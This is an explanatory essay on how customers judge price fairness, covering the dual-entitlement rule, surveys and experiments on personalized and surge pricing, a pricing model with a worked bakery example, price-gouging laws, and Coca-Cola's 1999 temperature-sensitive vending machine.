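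Konow (2001) used a simpler case, very similar to one that Kahneman and colleagues had tried in Toronto. A factory that sells a table for $150 finds a supplier who charges $20 less for the materials. His US respondents said the fair price was now $138, which gives buyers $12 of the $20 saving.

The rule needs one extra number to cover these answers. Call it *λ*, the share of a saving that buyers expect to receive. When the cost falls from *c₀* to *c₁*, the new price passes if

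*p₁ ≤ p₀ − λ(c₀ − c₁)*

*λ* is 0 under the strict dual-entitlement rule and 1 under cost-plus pricing. The Toronto averages put it between 0.2 and 0.5, and Konow's figure is 0.6. Whatever the value of *λ*, the seller may still pass on cost increases in full.

The average can mislead, however, because it would also be $138 if 60 percent of respondents named $130 and the other 40 percent saw no need for any change. Respondents would then be following two different rules, and hardly any would believe in splitting the difference. The form of the question matters too. People asked to name a fair price tend to name one that shares the saving, but when they are asked only to accept or reject the seller's keeping all of it, about half accept. That acceptance is a safer guide for a seller who wants to avoid complaints than for one who wants to be admired.

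Culture seems to affect *λ* as well. In *Culture, Relationship Norms, and Dual Entitlement*, Chen, Bolton and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that firms in collectivist countries, where people think of themselves more as members of a group, are less likely to raise prices when costs rise but not lower them when costs fall. Their explanation is that consumers there consider this practice less fair. A difference between countries could have many other causes, so for *Dual Entitlement Revisited* (2020) the researchers also prompted individual consumers to think of themselves either as independent or as part of a group. Those prompted to think of themselves as part of a group considered the practice less fair, and managers' pricing decisions differed in the same way.

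Buyers also differ in whom they compare themselves with. Bolton, Keh and Alba found in *How do price fairness perceptions differ across culture?* that Chinese consumers cared more than American ones whether the buyer they compared themselves with belonged to their own group. A person can lose "face", or standing among people who know each other, when a friend paid less, but not when a stranger did. The inequality doesn't include who else bought the product, so it gives the same result in both cases.

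### Paying the same for less

During the pandemic, many sellers kept their prices the same while the product got worse, a case the dual-entitlement rule does not cover. For example, gyms and universities moved classes online, and hotels closed their pools.

Friedman and Toubia studied such cases in ten online experiments between May and September 2020. In the first, 344 people read about a yoga studio that could no longer teach indoors and kept its usual price. In one version, the studio moved its classes online, where customers valued them $5 less, and its expenses stayed the same. In the other, it moved them to a covered patio, which customers liked just as well, and its expenses fell by $5 per customer. On a nine-point fairness scale, keeping the price scored 5.95 in the online version and 6.57 in the patio version.

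The difference is modest, and both scores are on the fair side of the scale, but it conflicts with a view of fairness based only on profit. The studio that moved online earned no more than before, while the one on the patio earned an extra $5 each time. People were more lenient toward the patio studio because its customers had lost nothing. Friedman and Toubia conclude that buyers feel entitled to the usual benefit from a purchase (what it is worth to them minus what they pay), not just to the usual price.

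A university that moves its teaching online may do better to present a fee cut as passing on its savings than as compensation for a poorer product. In a study with 545 people, a 5 percent tuition cut scored 6.91 when the university said it was passing on its savings and 6.00 when it presented the cut as compensation for online classes. Follow-up studies found a difference in the same direction, although in one of them it could have been due to chance. Perhaps compensation sounds like an admission that students are still owed something, while nobody strictly expects a seller to pass on a saving.

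Kahneman and colleagues left open whether a business with fewer customers may charge each of them a larger share of the rent. Four more studies bear on this question, which hotels and airlines faced when they had to keep people apart. Respondents thought a price increase was fairer when it paid for a direct expense, such as extra cleaning staff, than when the firm had cut capacity and had fewer customers to cover the same bills. They seem to give more weight to money spent on the room or seat they are buying. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* similarly observes that passengers furious about Uber's surge pricing seldom mentioned that the company had never reported a profit as of 2020.

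### Getting used to a price

If people judge prices against what they are used to, an unfair price that lasts long enough should eventually seem fair. Kahneman and colleagues expected this. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky took that expectation as the starting point for three laboratory experiments with 444 participants.

In their main experiment, people divided 100 chips that they could exchange for money. One person, the proposer, offered a split, and another, the responder, accepted or refused it. For the first 15 rounds, each person played in one of two markets. Either two proposers competed for a single responder and had to offer most of the chips, or two responders competed for a single proposer and had to settle for very little. Everyone then played another 15 rounds in pairs with no competition. Each responder now named the smallest offer they would accept, and if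 the offer was lower, neither player got anything.

A responder in these later rounds resembles a customer deciding how bad a deal has to be before walking away. In the first of these rounds, responders used to generous offers set a minimum acceptable offer 36 percent higher than those used to poor offers did. About half of that gap remained fifteen rounds later. All the responders faced the same game, so their earlier experience should have made no difference if they had a fixed idea of fairness.

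Herz and Taubinsky estimate that between half and three quarters of the effect came from seeing what others offered and accepted, and the rest from a person's own gains and losses. The estimate draws on two variations of the experiment. In the second experiment, proposers and responders swapped roles halfway through, so people who had seen low offers accepted had made those offers rather than received them. In the third, everyone learned the average offers in both markets. Customers might therefore get used to high prices partly by seeing other people pay them.

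A high price today makes a high price next year easier for customers to accept, so a new firm has a reason not to open with deep discounts. This also implies that a shop whose competitors close down cannot immediately charge what its new position would allow, because its customers still remember the old prices.

Herz and Taubinsky's results fit a shift of about 50 percent in what people considered fair, but they fit equally well if people kept their standard and cared about 50 percent less when an offer fell short of it. A customer who buys something in a shop may therefore have come to think the price is fair, or may still think it unfair and buy anyway.

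Dutch attitudes to air fares look more like the second kind. In November 2016, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked a representative sample of 1,202 Dutch adults to rate the acceptability of 15 pricing practices from 1 to 7 (*Does everyone have a price?*, 2019). They summarized the answers as "net acceptability", the percentage choosing 6 or 7 minus the percentage choosing 1 or 2.

| Practice | Net acceptability |
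|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for loyalty-card holders | +32 |
| Student discount | +27 |
| DVD costs more in its first six months | −2 |
| Holiday cottage costs more during school holidays | −25 |
| Hotel room costs more on weekdays than at weekends | −28 |
| Umbrella costs more in the rain, almost sold out | −44 |
| Umbrella costs more in the rain, not sold out | −47 |
| Supermarket charges more in a street with high rents | −48 |
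| Airline raises the fare when seats are almost sold out | −56 |
| McDonald's charges more at an airport, though its costs are no higher | −58 |
| Hotel booking site charges Apple users more | −75 |

Airlines had been raising fares on nearly full planes for decades, yet people disliked this more than they disliked shops raising umbrella prices in the rain. Charging more for cottages during school holidays is just as old a custom, and far more people opposed it than supported it. People still book flights and cottages, so decades of practice have done more to make them tolerate these prices than approve of them.

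Familiarity may make some price differences seem fairer, such as those between lunch and dinner that Kimes and Wirtz asked diners about. But a restaurant prints both prices on its menu, so a diner who chooses lunch knows what dinner would have cost. An airline passenger rarely knows what the fare was yesterday or will be tomorrow.

Tolerance of changing prices in one market doesn't seem to carry over to others. Americans have grown used to them for flights, hotel rooms and rides, but the prospect of them for everyday purchases has made people angry and confused, according to *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times from October 2026. This is a reporter's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the idea that people have a separate reference transaction for each kind of seller, so that a shopper compares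 today's grocery bill with last week's rather than with Uber's fares.

### Prices set from personal data

The practice at the bottom of the Dutch table is a booking site charging Apple users more, which only 2 percent of respondents found acceptable. It is the table's only online example that uses information about the buyer. In an earlier survey, in April 2016, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked 1,233 people about personalized pricing in general. More than 80 percent found it unfair, and more than 72 percent leaned toward prohibiting it.

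Calling the price difference a discount helped only a little. About 65 percent of respondents still found it unacceptable for a web store to base discounts on people's online behavior. Self-interest does not explain this, because the answers hardly changed when the discount went to somebody else instead of the respondents themselves.

Fifty-seven percent of these people said they had never experienced personalized pricing online, so many were judging a practice they had not knowingly encountered. Four percent said they had experienced it often or very often. A majority worried that a store could adjust prices without their noticing, and almost 80 percent thought stores should have to tell customers about it.

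Yet the most popular practice in the table, the supermarket loyalty card, also depends on data about customers. Cardholders can seldom find out what discounts others receive. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suspect that the Dutch see nothing remarkable in loyalty cards because nearly everyone has one. It probably also matters that customers choose to sign up for the card, whereas a shopper whose price depends on using an Apple computer has not chosen to join a pricing scheme. The survey therefore does not show that people object to the use of data itself, or to the software that uses it. Respondents were not asked to judge the same price difference both when an algorithm set it and when a shopkeeper did.

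Only 32 percent of US consumers trust retailers to offer fair prices, according to The Week's *Retail* (2026). Some of this distrust rests on mistaken beliefs. The Los Angeles Times describes false rumors that Walmart's new digital shelf labels scan shoppers' faces or phones. Decodo, which collects data from websites, found that about half of the US price changes it recorded in 2025 were decreases, though consumers tend to assume that dynamic pricing only raises prices.

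### From disapproval to law

Lawmakers have long written fairness norms about prices into law. Talmudic law limited the markup on essential goods to 20 percent of the cost of production, and officials in 18th-century Rouen set the price of bread by adding up the baker's costs and allowing him a "modest profit". Both are cost-plus pricing. Modern price-gouging laws in the United States are closer to dual entitlement, because they generally exempt increases that higher costs justify.

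Price-gouging laws also protect the reference price. Under California's law, as Buccafusco and colleagues explain, a store that sold hand sanitizer for $3 before an emergency could not charge $4 during the next 30 days, but a store that had already been charging $5 could keep doing so. If legislators had mainly wanted poor people to be able to afford sanitizer, they should have been more concerned about the $5 price than the $4 one.

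A law can be stricter than the norm behind it. In the 2020 survey, about three fifths of respondents said the government should do nothing about a supermarket that raised the price of sanitizer by a third. In many states, an increase of that size during an emergency would be illegal on its face.

Lawmakers have since turned to personal data. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports. The grocery laws in Maryland and New Jersey make exceptions for certain loyalty discounts, in line with the Dutch answers. Connecticut has also enacted restrictions, which cover a broad range of retail purchases.

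In October, the FTC was still proposing a policy to warn companies that they may be breaking consumer protection law if they use personal data to set individual prices and don't disclose it. The agency has also demanded that nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, explain how they use such data in pricing, according to The Week.

Older laws already cover some of these practices. In 2022, California prosecutors sued Target, alleging that its app showed lower prices before customers entered a store and raised them once they were inside. Target said the feature only gave customers accurate prices, which can differ between stores and sales channels, and denied that it personalized prices. It agreed to pay $5 million and accepted a ban on using a phone's location to raise prices.

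It is unclear how many companies set personalized prices. An FTC staff report in January 2025 found that firms selling tools for tailoring prices and promotions had at least 250 clients, but it did not establish how those clients used the tools. Surge pricing in supermarkets seems to be even rarer. Researchers who followed one grocery chain found virtually none after it installed digital labels. So the states are restricting personalized pricing before most shoppers have knowingly encountered it. Airline passengers had decades to get used to changing fares, but grocery shoppers in Maryland and New Jersey will not have the same chance with personalized prices.

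### What a fixed list of rules would miss

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius looked for features that would separate the acceptable practices in their survey from the unacceptable ones, but every feature they considered had exceptions. This suggests that a seller couldn't reduce these norms to a list of rules such as "don't raise prices in a shortage" and "call it a discount".

Scarcity made almost no difference. A higher price for umbrellas scored −44 when only a few were left and −47 when the rack was full, though an economist would defend the first more readily. It also wasn't enough for higher prices to be well known, as they are for cottages in the school holidays and food at airports. People may resent having no alternative once they are past airport security, but the supermarket in the expensive street also scored badly, even though its customers could walk a few blocks to a cheaper one.

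That supermarket also fits poorly with the dual-entitlement rule. Its rent is higher, and most of the Canadian respondents had allowed a landlord to charge more for a building with costlier foundations. The Dutch may have compared the store with the chain's other branches, or may not have counted rent as part of the cost of a carton of milk. Anyone relying on a list that said "higher costs justify higher prices" would have wrongly expected them to accept the price.

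Customers also differ in which prices they accept. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius added up each person's 15 ratings for a total between 15 and 105. A person 40 years older than another scored about 11 points lower on average, women scored about 5 points lower than men, and people with more education or income scored higher. A price that younger customers accept may therefore draw objections from older ones.

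How a seller uses the extra money can also matter more to people than why the price rose. When Buccafusco and colleagues told people that the extra revenue from more expensive sanitizer would pay for workers' leave, the share calling the increase unfair fell from just under half to less than a fifth, although the seller's costs and the shortage were unchanged. The same respondents judged a moderate increase more favorably after thinking about a large one, so whether a price seems fair can depend on which other price the customer saw first.

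## How an unfair price costs the seller

Disapproval costs a seller money only if buyers see a higher price, blame the seller for it and then buy less. They may instead guess correctly that the seller's costs have gone up, or they may resent the price and pay it anyway, as Dutch air travelers seem to do.

### Guessing the cost and the motive

Real shoppers, unlike the Canadian respondents, seldom know what a seller has paid. They compare the price with their vague idea of what the product costs to supply, and the difference is the perceived markup.

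That opinion can be badly wrong, partly because people notice higher prices more readily than higher costs. In 1997, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky asked 362 people in New Jersey to imagine that six months of inflation had raised all pay, benefits and prices by about 25 percent. A leather armchair they had planned to buy for $400 now cost $500. The chair would still take the same share of their income, yet 38 percent said they would be less likely to buy it, and only 7 percent said they would be more likely. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns*, by the economists Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, argues that customers don't fully allow for the matching rise in the shop's costs, so the shop seems to be taking more profit.

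The answers could also come from money illusion, the habit of thinking in dollars rather than in what dollars will buy. Five hundred dollars may sound like a lot for a chair, even to people who think the shop is fair. The question wasn't about fairness, so we can't tell from the answers whether people blamed the seller.

Bolton, Warlop and Alba (2003), in *Consumer perceptions of price (un)fairness*, report that consumers tend to believe prices are well above what would be fair. People underestimated inflation, attributed too much of the difference between two prices to profit, and overlooked many of the seller's costs. Showing them past prices, explaining why prices differed and reminding them of costs helped only modestly. Explaining on a sign that the rent has gone up will therefore win over only some customers. French bakers evidently think such explanations are worthwhile, since their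 trade union breaks down the cost of bread, and the reasons for any increase, in minute detail.

Buyers also infer why the seller raised the price, and Campbell (1999) argued in *Why did you do that?* that this inferred motive affects whether the price seems fair. Heyman and Mellers cite her for evidence that people accept an increase more readily when the motive is charitable. The doll auction in aid of UNICEF fits this, but giving the money away removes both the seller's profit and the greedy motive, so the example can't show whether the profit or the motive had offended people. The landlord who raised the rent because his tenant had taken a job nearby is a better example, since his reason seems to have made the increase so unpopular.

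People may also think about what a price does to those who can't pay it. Researchers at UC Riverside (2025) found that a high price for hearing aids can seem far more unfair than a similar price for diamond earrings. Someone who goes without a hearing aid may lose touch with other people, but going without the earrings does no harm. The researchers call this "inferred harm", and it would explain why a seller of necessities takes a bigger risk by charging a high price than a jeweler does.

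### Customers who stop and customers who cut back

Julio Rotemberg's *Customer anger at price increases* (2005) presented the first theory that uses fairness to explain why prices change slowly. Customers in his model want a firm to be at least somewhat altruistic, meaning that it gives some weight to their welfare as well as to its profit. They can't observe this directly, so after every price change they consider whether a sufficiently altruistic firm might have set the new price. They assume the firm is altruistic enough, and buy the normal amount, until the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. They then buy nothing, because they want to reduce the firm's profit.

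Suppose an innkeeper's regular guests think a considerate owner might charge up to $112 a night, and they all stop booking if the price goes above that. If the inn charges $111 and its costs rise by $2 a room, the owner is better off absorbing the $2 than raising the price to $113 and losing those guests. This is why firms in Rotemberg's model don't change their prices after small cost increases. These firms all care only about profit, so the customers who keep buying have misjudged them.

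Eyster and colleagues find it more realistic that customers gradually buy less as a price seems more unfair. A customer does this because she enjoys a product less when she thinks she has paid too much for it, not because she wants to hurt the seller. In the model, her satisfaction depends on the number of units she buys multiplied by a fairness factor *F*, which falls as the perceived markup rises.

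To work out the perceived markup, she first has to estimate the seller's cost. Write *p* for the price, *b* for what she believed the cost to be before she saw the price, and *k* for what she believes afterward. Then

*k = b^γ × [p(ε − 1)/ε]^(1 − γ)*

Here *ε* (epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand when nobody cares about fairness. If it is 2, a 1 percent price increase reduces sales by about 2 percent. A seller without competitors facing such customers makes the most profit by charging *ε/(ε − 1)* times its cost. The term in square brackets is the cost a customer would infer from the price by assuming this standard markup. The number *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how firmly she holds to her earlier belief, *b*. At 1 she ignores the price, and near 0 she relies almost entirely on it.

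The perceived markup is a ratio,

*m = p/k*

so a value of 2 means that she thinks the price is twice the cost. For the fairness factor, the economists use

*F = 1 − θ[m − ε/(ε − 1)]*

where *θ* (theta) measures how much she cares about fairness. At the standard markup, *F* equals 1 and has no effect. The number of units sold is then proportional to

*p^(−ε) × F^(ε − 1)*

A higher price therefore reduces sales twice, through the usual effect of price on demand and through *F*.

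The seller knows all this and sets the most profitable price. Suppose customers have had time to get used to that price and think its markup acceptable, so that *F* is 1. The ratio of the price to the seller's true cost is then

*M = 1 + 1/[(1 + γθ)ε − 1]*

Pass-through, *β* (beta), is the percentage by which the price rises when cost rises by 1 percent:

*β = 1/(1 + A/B)*, where *A = γ²θ[(1 + θ)ε − 1]* and *B = (ε − 1)(1 + γθ)[(1 + γθ)ε − 1]*

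If customers don't care about fairness, *θ* is 0, *M* is the standard markup and *β* is 1.

### A loaf of bread with and without resentment

Suppose a town's only bakery spends $3 to make a loaf, and *ε* is 2. Without fairness concerns, the baker charges twice her cost, or $6. If her cost rises 10 percent to $3.30, her price also rises 10 percent, to $6.60.

Now let *θ* be 2 and *γ* be 0.5. The formula for *M* gives 1 + 1/3, so the baker charges only $4. Her customers think a loaf costs $2 to make and have come to accept paying twice that. They are wrong about the cost, but they can't tell that from the price.

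Pass-through is now about 0.71. The formula is exact only for very small changes, and solving the model for a full 10 percent increase in cost gives a new price of about $4.27, compared with $4.40 if the markup had stayed the same. The customers' estimate of the cost rises from $2.00 to about $2.07. They therefore attribute 7 cents of the price increase to higher costs and 20 cents to the baker, although her profit on each loaf has fallen from $1.00 to 97 cents. Sales fall by about 24 percent, roughly twice as much as they would from the higher price alone.

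The baker's restraint depends on her customers' mistakes about her costs. If they could work out her true cost from the price, they would infer the same markup from any price she might sensibly charge, and she would go back to charging $6. If she could show them her books, she would still charge less than $6, but she would pass on cost increases in full.

The model explains less about price increases after snowstorms. If twice as many people want bread and each responds to the price as before, the baker's most profitable price doesn't change, because she would sell twice as much at any price. Only a seller who runs short, or whose customers become less sensitive to price, gains by charging more. Customers in the model also don't know why a price rose, so they resent an increase caused by costlier flour as much as one caused by higher demand. This fits the finding that American and Israeli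 respondents who were given no reason for a price increase judged it as harshly as those who were told that demand had risen.

Eyster and colleagues assume that people mind an increase in the perceived markup at least as much as they welcome an equal decrease, but say they found no evidence on this. Their main prediction, incomplete pass-through, fits four studies of manufacturers in Sweden, India, Mexico and the United States, which estimated pass-through at between 0.2 and 0.7, with an average of about 0.4. But other theories in which customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise also predict incomplete pass-through, without appealing to fairness. And manufacturers often sell to other businesses, which may know a good deal about their suppliers' costs.

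### What people say they would do

Most of the direct evidence that customers leave comes from surveys. Kahneman and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents said they would avoid the drugstore that had exploited its competitor's closure, and 69 percent of another sample said they would switch if the nearer store discriminated against its older workers. Customers in the second case would lose nothing by staying, which suggests that people sometimes leave because of what they think of the seller rather than what they pay.

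*Pricing under Fairness Concerns* describes a study in which Urbany, Madden and Dickson (1989) telephoned 40 US consumers about a bank that introduces a 25-cent surcharge at its cash machines. When higher costs justified the surcharge, 58 percent called it fair, compared with 29 percent without that justification. Of those who thought it unfair, 52 percent were inclined to switch banks, compared with 35 percent of the others.

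About a third of the people who saw nothing wrong with the surcharge would also have left, presumably because they didn't want to pay it. Resentment could explain at most the remaining 17 percentage points, and with 40 respondents a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The people who called the surcharge unfair may also have used cash machines the most. The study is useful mainly for showing that customers may leave over a price increase without thinking it unfair.

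All these figures come from telephone surveys, where people could say they would leave without having to do it. Changing banks means new cards and a morning of paperwork, and many who threaten to do it never will. Kahneman and colleagues partly addressed this problem with experiments that used real money. In one, a person proposed how to divide $10 with a stranger, who could accept the offer or refuse it and leave them both with nothing. A majority of recipients were willing to give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division. In another, students could share $12 equally with somebody who had treated a third person unfairly, or $10 equally with somebody who had been fair. About three quarters chose the $10, which cost each of them a dollar.

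These students paid a dollar to punish someone who had done them no harm. But that is a small sum, and the choice took only a few seconds. The experimenter had also made fairness the only thing to think about, while a shopper in a hurry has other concerns.

### What customers did

Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, measured customers' behavior in a 28-month randomized field experiment with more than 50,000 people. According to the trade magazine JCK, the firm in the experiment sold durable goods and didn't usually offer discounts. It mailed two versions of a catalog, one with discounts of more than 60 percent and one with discounts of 34 percent. Some people who opened the catalog had already bought one of the products at a higher price.

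JCK reports that customers who received the version with deeper discounts placed 14.8 percent fewer orders over the 28 months. Average revenue from the affected customers fell by more than $90. They bought less of the firm's other products too, and many stopped buying from it altogether. Anderson and Simester describe this as an apparent boycott. It lasted throughout the experiment and reduced the firm's profits by about $155,000. They found similar results at a second firm, which sold a different kind of product.

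This is strong evidence that a price can drive customers away for years, but these customers left after a price cut. They were angry, or at least disappointed, because they had paid more than the firm was now asking. The dual-entitlement rule lets a seller cut prices freely, so it would not have predicted the boycott. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many customers a hardware store would lose by charging $20 for a snow shovel. The customers might also have learned to wait for the next sale, but the researchers report ruling out alternative explanations.

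The boycott fits Rotemberg's model better than that of Eyster and colleagues, because customers stopped buying altogether instead of only cutting back. The difference can be hard for a seller to see in total sales. If each customer stops buying at a different price, total sales fall smoothly as the price rises, even though every individual either buys as usual or leaves. A firm would have to follow individual customers, as Anderson and Simester did, to find out which kind of customers it has.

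In the laboratory experiment in *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, buyers were less likely to buy if they had to pay more than another customer, but they showed no general hostility to sellers who charged people different amounts. Sellers still avoided charging different prices when everyone could see them, apparently because they expected a bad reaction.

The damage does not always last. *Reference-Dependent Pricing* (Xu, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 800 vending machines. Randomly chosen machines charged different base prices for three to six months, and then all of them charged the same discounted prices. Customer numbers fell immediately after a price increase but recovered over time. This fits the idea that people compare a price with those they have recently paid and gradually get used to the new one.

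A customer who walks past a vending machine may just think the snack looks expensive compared with last month's price, without necessarily feeling that anyone has behaved badly. The catalog customers had more reason to hold a grudge, because they had already spent their money and could see exactly how much they would have saved by waiting. That may be why the boycott lasted more than two years, while the vending machine customers came back.

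### Why firms say they hold their prices

If unfair prices drive customers away, experienced managers should know it. The economist Alan Blinder and his colleagues interviewed 200 US firms between 1990 and 1992 and asked why they didn't change their prices more often. Sixty-four percent said customers do not tolerate price increases after demand rises, while 71 percent said customers tolerate them after costs rise. The managers had evidently noticed the same rule that Kahneman and colleagues found by telephoning households.

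Researchers in 13 other countries then ran similar surveys, which together reached more than 12,000 firms. In a typical survey, researchers described several of economists' theories about why prices stay put, and managers said how well each one described their own firm. Eyster and colleagues ranked the theories by how relevant managers considered them, with 1 as the most relevant.

| Theory | What it claims | Average rank |
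|---|---|---|
| Implicit contracts | Firms tacitly agree to keep prices stable, perhaps out of fairness to customers | 1.9 |
| Nominal contracts | A written contract already fixes the price | 2.6 |
| Coordination failure | Firms wait for competitors to move first, or fear losing many customers if they raise prices alone | 3.6 |
| Pricing points | Prices such as $9.99 have a special psychological significance | 7.5 |
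| Menu costs | Changing a price costs money | 9.1 |
| Information delays | Firms get the information, or make the decision, too slowly | 10.2 |

Menu costs, named after the expense of printing a new menu, rank low here, although economists often use them to explain sluggish prices. Competition ranks much higher. US managers ranked coordination failure above every other theory in the table and put implicit contracts further down. The wording of implicit contracts, the top theory overall, is also rather loose. A manager who agrees that firms keep prices stable "perhaps out of fairness" may be thinking of a long relationship with a few large customers. Most people would also rather tell an interviewer that they are fair than that they are afraid of a competitor.

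The French bakers are more convincing because they described what they do in particular situations. Eyster and colleagues interviewed 31 of them in 2007, in Paris, Grenoble, Aix-en-Provence and Paimpol. The bakers raised the price of bread when the cost of flour, utilities or wages rose. They refused to raise it on weekends, during the summer tourist season, or when a local competitor went on vacation, and said that customers would think this unfair and go elsewhere.

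A baker whose competitor is away for August has less competition than usual, so competition alone can't easily explain why she doesn't raise her price. She might be thinking of September, when the competitor comes back, but customers would punish her then only if they remembered the August increase and resented it.

Sellers have also held prices when a disaster left goods in short supply. Kahneman and colleagues cite Dacy and Kunreuther (1969), who found that prices often stayed at their usual level after disasters. As with gasoline on the West Coast in 1920, sellers in a shortage can easily sell everything at a higher price, so fear of unsold stock can't explain why they hold back. They may want to keep customers, but they may also feel sorry for their neighbors. In states that now have price-gouging laws, sellers also have to consider fines, so recent disasters there would be a poorer test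 of the norm.

### Digital labels and the price of ice cream

Supermarkets' switch from paper to digital shelf labels allows a direct test of the menu-cost explanation. Walmart says its employees used to need two days to change the labels on the 120,000 items in a typical store, and that digital labels have cut this to a few minutes, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. If labor were all that had kept supermarkets from charging more for ice cream on a hot afternoon, they should have started doing so once they had digital labels.

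Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Evan Sanders and Robert Bray looked for surge pricing at an unnamed US grocery chain that began installing digital shelf labels in October 2022. Their price data, from 2019 to 2024, included more than 180 million observations from 114 stores in four states, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025). They treated short-lived price increases with no other explanation as a sign of surge pricing.

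They found "virtually no surge pricing" before or after the labels arrived. Before installation, 0.005 percent of products had a temporary price increase on any given day. Afterward the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points. A store with 100,000 products would have had about five such increases a day before the labels and between five and six after. Discounts became slightly more common.

According to UC San Diego, regular grocery prices tended to follow wholesale costs and competitors' prices, and most short-term changes came from manufacturers' promotions, which were usually planned well in advance. The labels made prices far easier to change, yet surges stayed about as rare as before. Menu costs are therefore a poor explanation for why surges were rare, at least once the labels were in place.

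The right explanation is harder to identify. Stamatopoulos argues in *Digital Shelf Labels* that grocers set prices to keep customers coming back, not to maximize profit from a single trip. He told the Associated Press that shoppers watch grocery prices closely and that stores don't want to risk angering them. The same reasoning applies to Okun's innkeeper, except that grocery customers return weekly rather than yearly. But Stamatopoulos also points out that grocers have to stay competitive and that customers' responses to prices are notoriously difficult to measure. A supermarket that doesn't know how a hot day affects demand for ice cream can't profit from the change, even if its customers would tolerate a higher price.

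The chain's pricing habits may also matter. It generally changed prices in all its stores at once, regardless of local demand or weather, so a heat wave in one city would have had little effect on prices there. Managers may prefer uniform prices because customers resent local differences, or because one price list is easier to maintain than 114.

Political pressure probably played a smaller part. Two US senators wrote to Kroger about digital labels in the fall of 2024, but by then the chain in the study had been installing its own for about two years. The study also looked only for short-lived increases, so it would probably have missed a store that raised the price of ice cream in June and lowered it in September, or one that offered smaller discounts in hot weather.

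The result comes from one chain, but people in the industry describe similar restraint elsewhere. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, which sells software to retailers, told the Associated Press that stores typically update digital labels on a regular schedule, often weekly, because shoppers value consistency. He said in the Los Angeles Times that price changes during the day are "exceedingly rare" in groceries and general merchandise. His company has an interest in calming the public, but his account agrees with the data.

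### Separating fairness from competition

Once menu costs are set aside, competition is the most serious alternative explanation. A supermarket that raises a price when its competitors don't may lose shoppers who think the increase is fair but find the same ice cream cheaper across the street. Neither the shelf labels nor the estimates of manufacturers' pass-through can distinguish these shoppers from offended ones. The firm surveys can't do it reliably either, since managers may not know why their customers leave.

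Carlton (1986) found that prices are less rigid in less concentrated industries, meaning those that a few large firms do not dominate. If competition were the main cause of rigid prices, prices should be most rigid in these industries. The model of Eyster and colleagues predicts Carlton's result, because pass-through rises with *ε*, which is higher when customers have more alternatives. But a competitive market without fairness concerns would also pass on costs quickly, so the result is stronger evidence against competition as a cause of rigid prices than for fairness.

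Laboratory experiments distinguish the two explanations better, because the experimenter controls what buyers know. Kachelmeier, Limberg and Schadewald (1991) and Renner and Tyran (2004) found that prices adjusted more after a change in costs when buyers could observe the costs than when they couldn't. Menu costs don't explain this difference, since showing buyers a seller's costs doesn't make prices cheaper to change. Fairness would explain it, because a buyer who can see that flour has become more expensive has less reason to suspect the baker of raising prices unfairly.

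Anderson and Simester's experiment also controls for competition. The firm decided at random who received which catalog, so both groups could turn to the same competitors at the same prices, and the difference in later orders must come from what the customers saw. It is the only one of these studies that measures lost business in dollars over years. In practice, though, resentment drives customers away only if they have somewhere else to go. The drugstore customers could threaten to leave because there was another drugstore five minutes away. The tenant with a new job around the corner may have been just as angry, but the landlord was counting on him to stay.

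## Coca-Cola's vending machine of 1999 and Wendy's menu boards of 2024

In October 1999, Douglas Ivester, the chairman and chief executive of Coca-Cola, described a vending machine that would charge more on hot days, when a thirsty person has almost as little choice as that tenant. The company soon denied that it planned to vary its prices. Wendy's backed down in a similar way in February 2024, after its new chief executive mentioned "dynamic pricing" to investors. People still cite both stories as warnings, although there is no good evidence that either company ever charged a customer the higher price.

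### Coca-Cola, October 1999

Ivester was talking to Veja, a Brazilian newsmagazine. He pointed out that people want a cold drink more when a championship final falls in the summer heat. "So, it is fair that it should be more expensive," he said, and the machine would "simply make this process automatic," according to *Coke Tests Vending Unit That Can Hike Prices in Hot Weather* (1999), a New York Times report from October 28. He also called Coca-Cola "a product whose utility varies from moment to moment," according to CNNfn's *Coke price rises with heat* (1999). (Veja appears in Portuguese, so the English wording is probably a translation.)

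Coca-Cola's chairman seems to have meant that a price is fair if it matches what the drink is worth to the buyer at that moment. Most of the Canadians who judged the snow shovel case would have disagreed. Buyers usually have to guess why a seller raised a price, but here the chairman had told them.

Coca-Cola refused to explain how the machine worked. The machine apparently needed only a temperature sensor and a computer chip to raise the price of a can, usually 75 cents. Rob Baskin, a company spokesman, said that Coca-Cola was also discussing prices that varied with demand at each machine.

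Coca-Cola had a strong reason to be interested in vending machines that could vary their prices. It and Pepsi had spent three years cutting prices against each other in supermarkets, and their earnings had suffered, while vending machines had largely escaped the discounting. Bill Pecoriello, a stock analyst, told the New York Times that machines were already the most profitable way to sell soft drinks, and he welcomed the plan. He saw a danger in price competition, not unfairness, because companies could also use the machines to undercut each other over a holiday weekend.

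Accounts differ on how far the testing had gone. Ivester said the company had tested the machine in Japan and was still evaluating the technology, CNNfn reported, while the company said none of the new machines were in use. Baskin said Coca-Cola had been looking at the technology for more than a year but had not placed it in any consumer market. Both men could be right if the Japanese test was in a laboratory or a warehouse. Gad Elmoznino, who worked for a Montreal modem maker, said some vending machines in Japan already adjusted their prices to the temperature outside. But he didn't say they were Coca-Cola's, and his company stood to sell modems for such machines.

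Pepsi spokesman Jeff Brown replied that machines like this "exploit consumers who live in warm climates." An unnamed beverage executive jokingly asked whether the next machine would X-ray people's pockets to see how much change they had and set the price accordingly, which would be a form of personalized pricing.

Coca-Cola then backed away. Baskin said that the company didn't expect price increases "any time soon, if ever," according to the South China Morning Post's *Coke left looking dumb over smart-vendor tests*. The company later denied any plan to vary prices and said it was exploring technology to keep machines stocked, run promotions and offer customers "an interactive experience."

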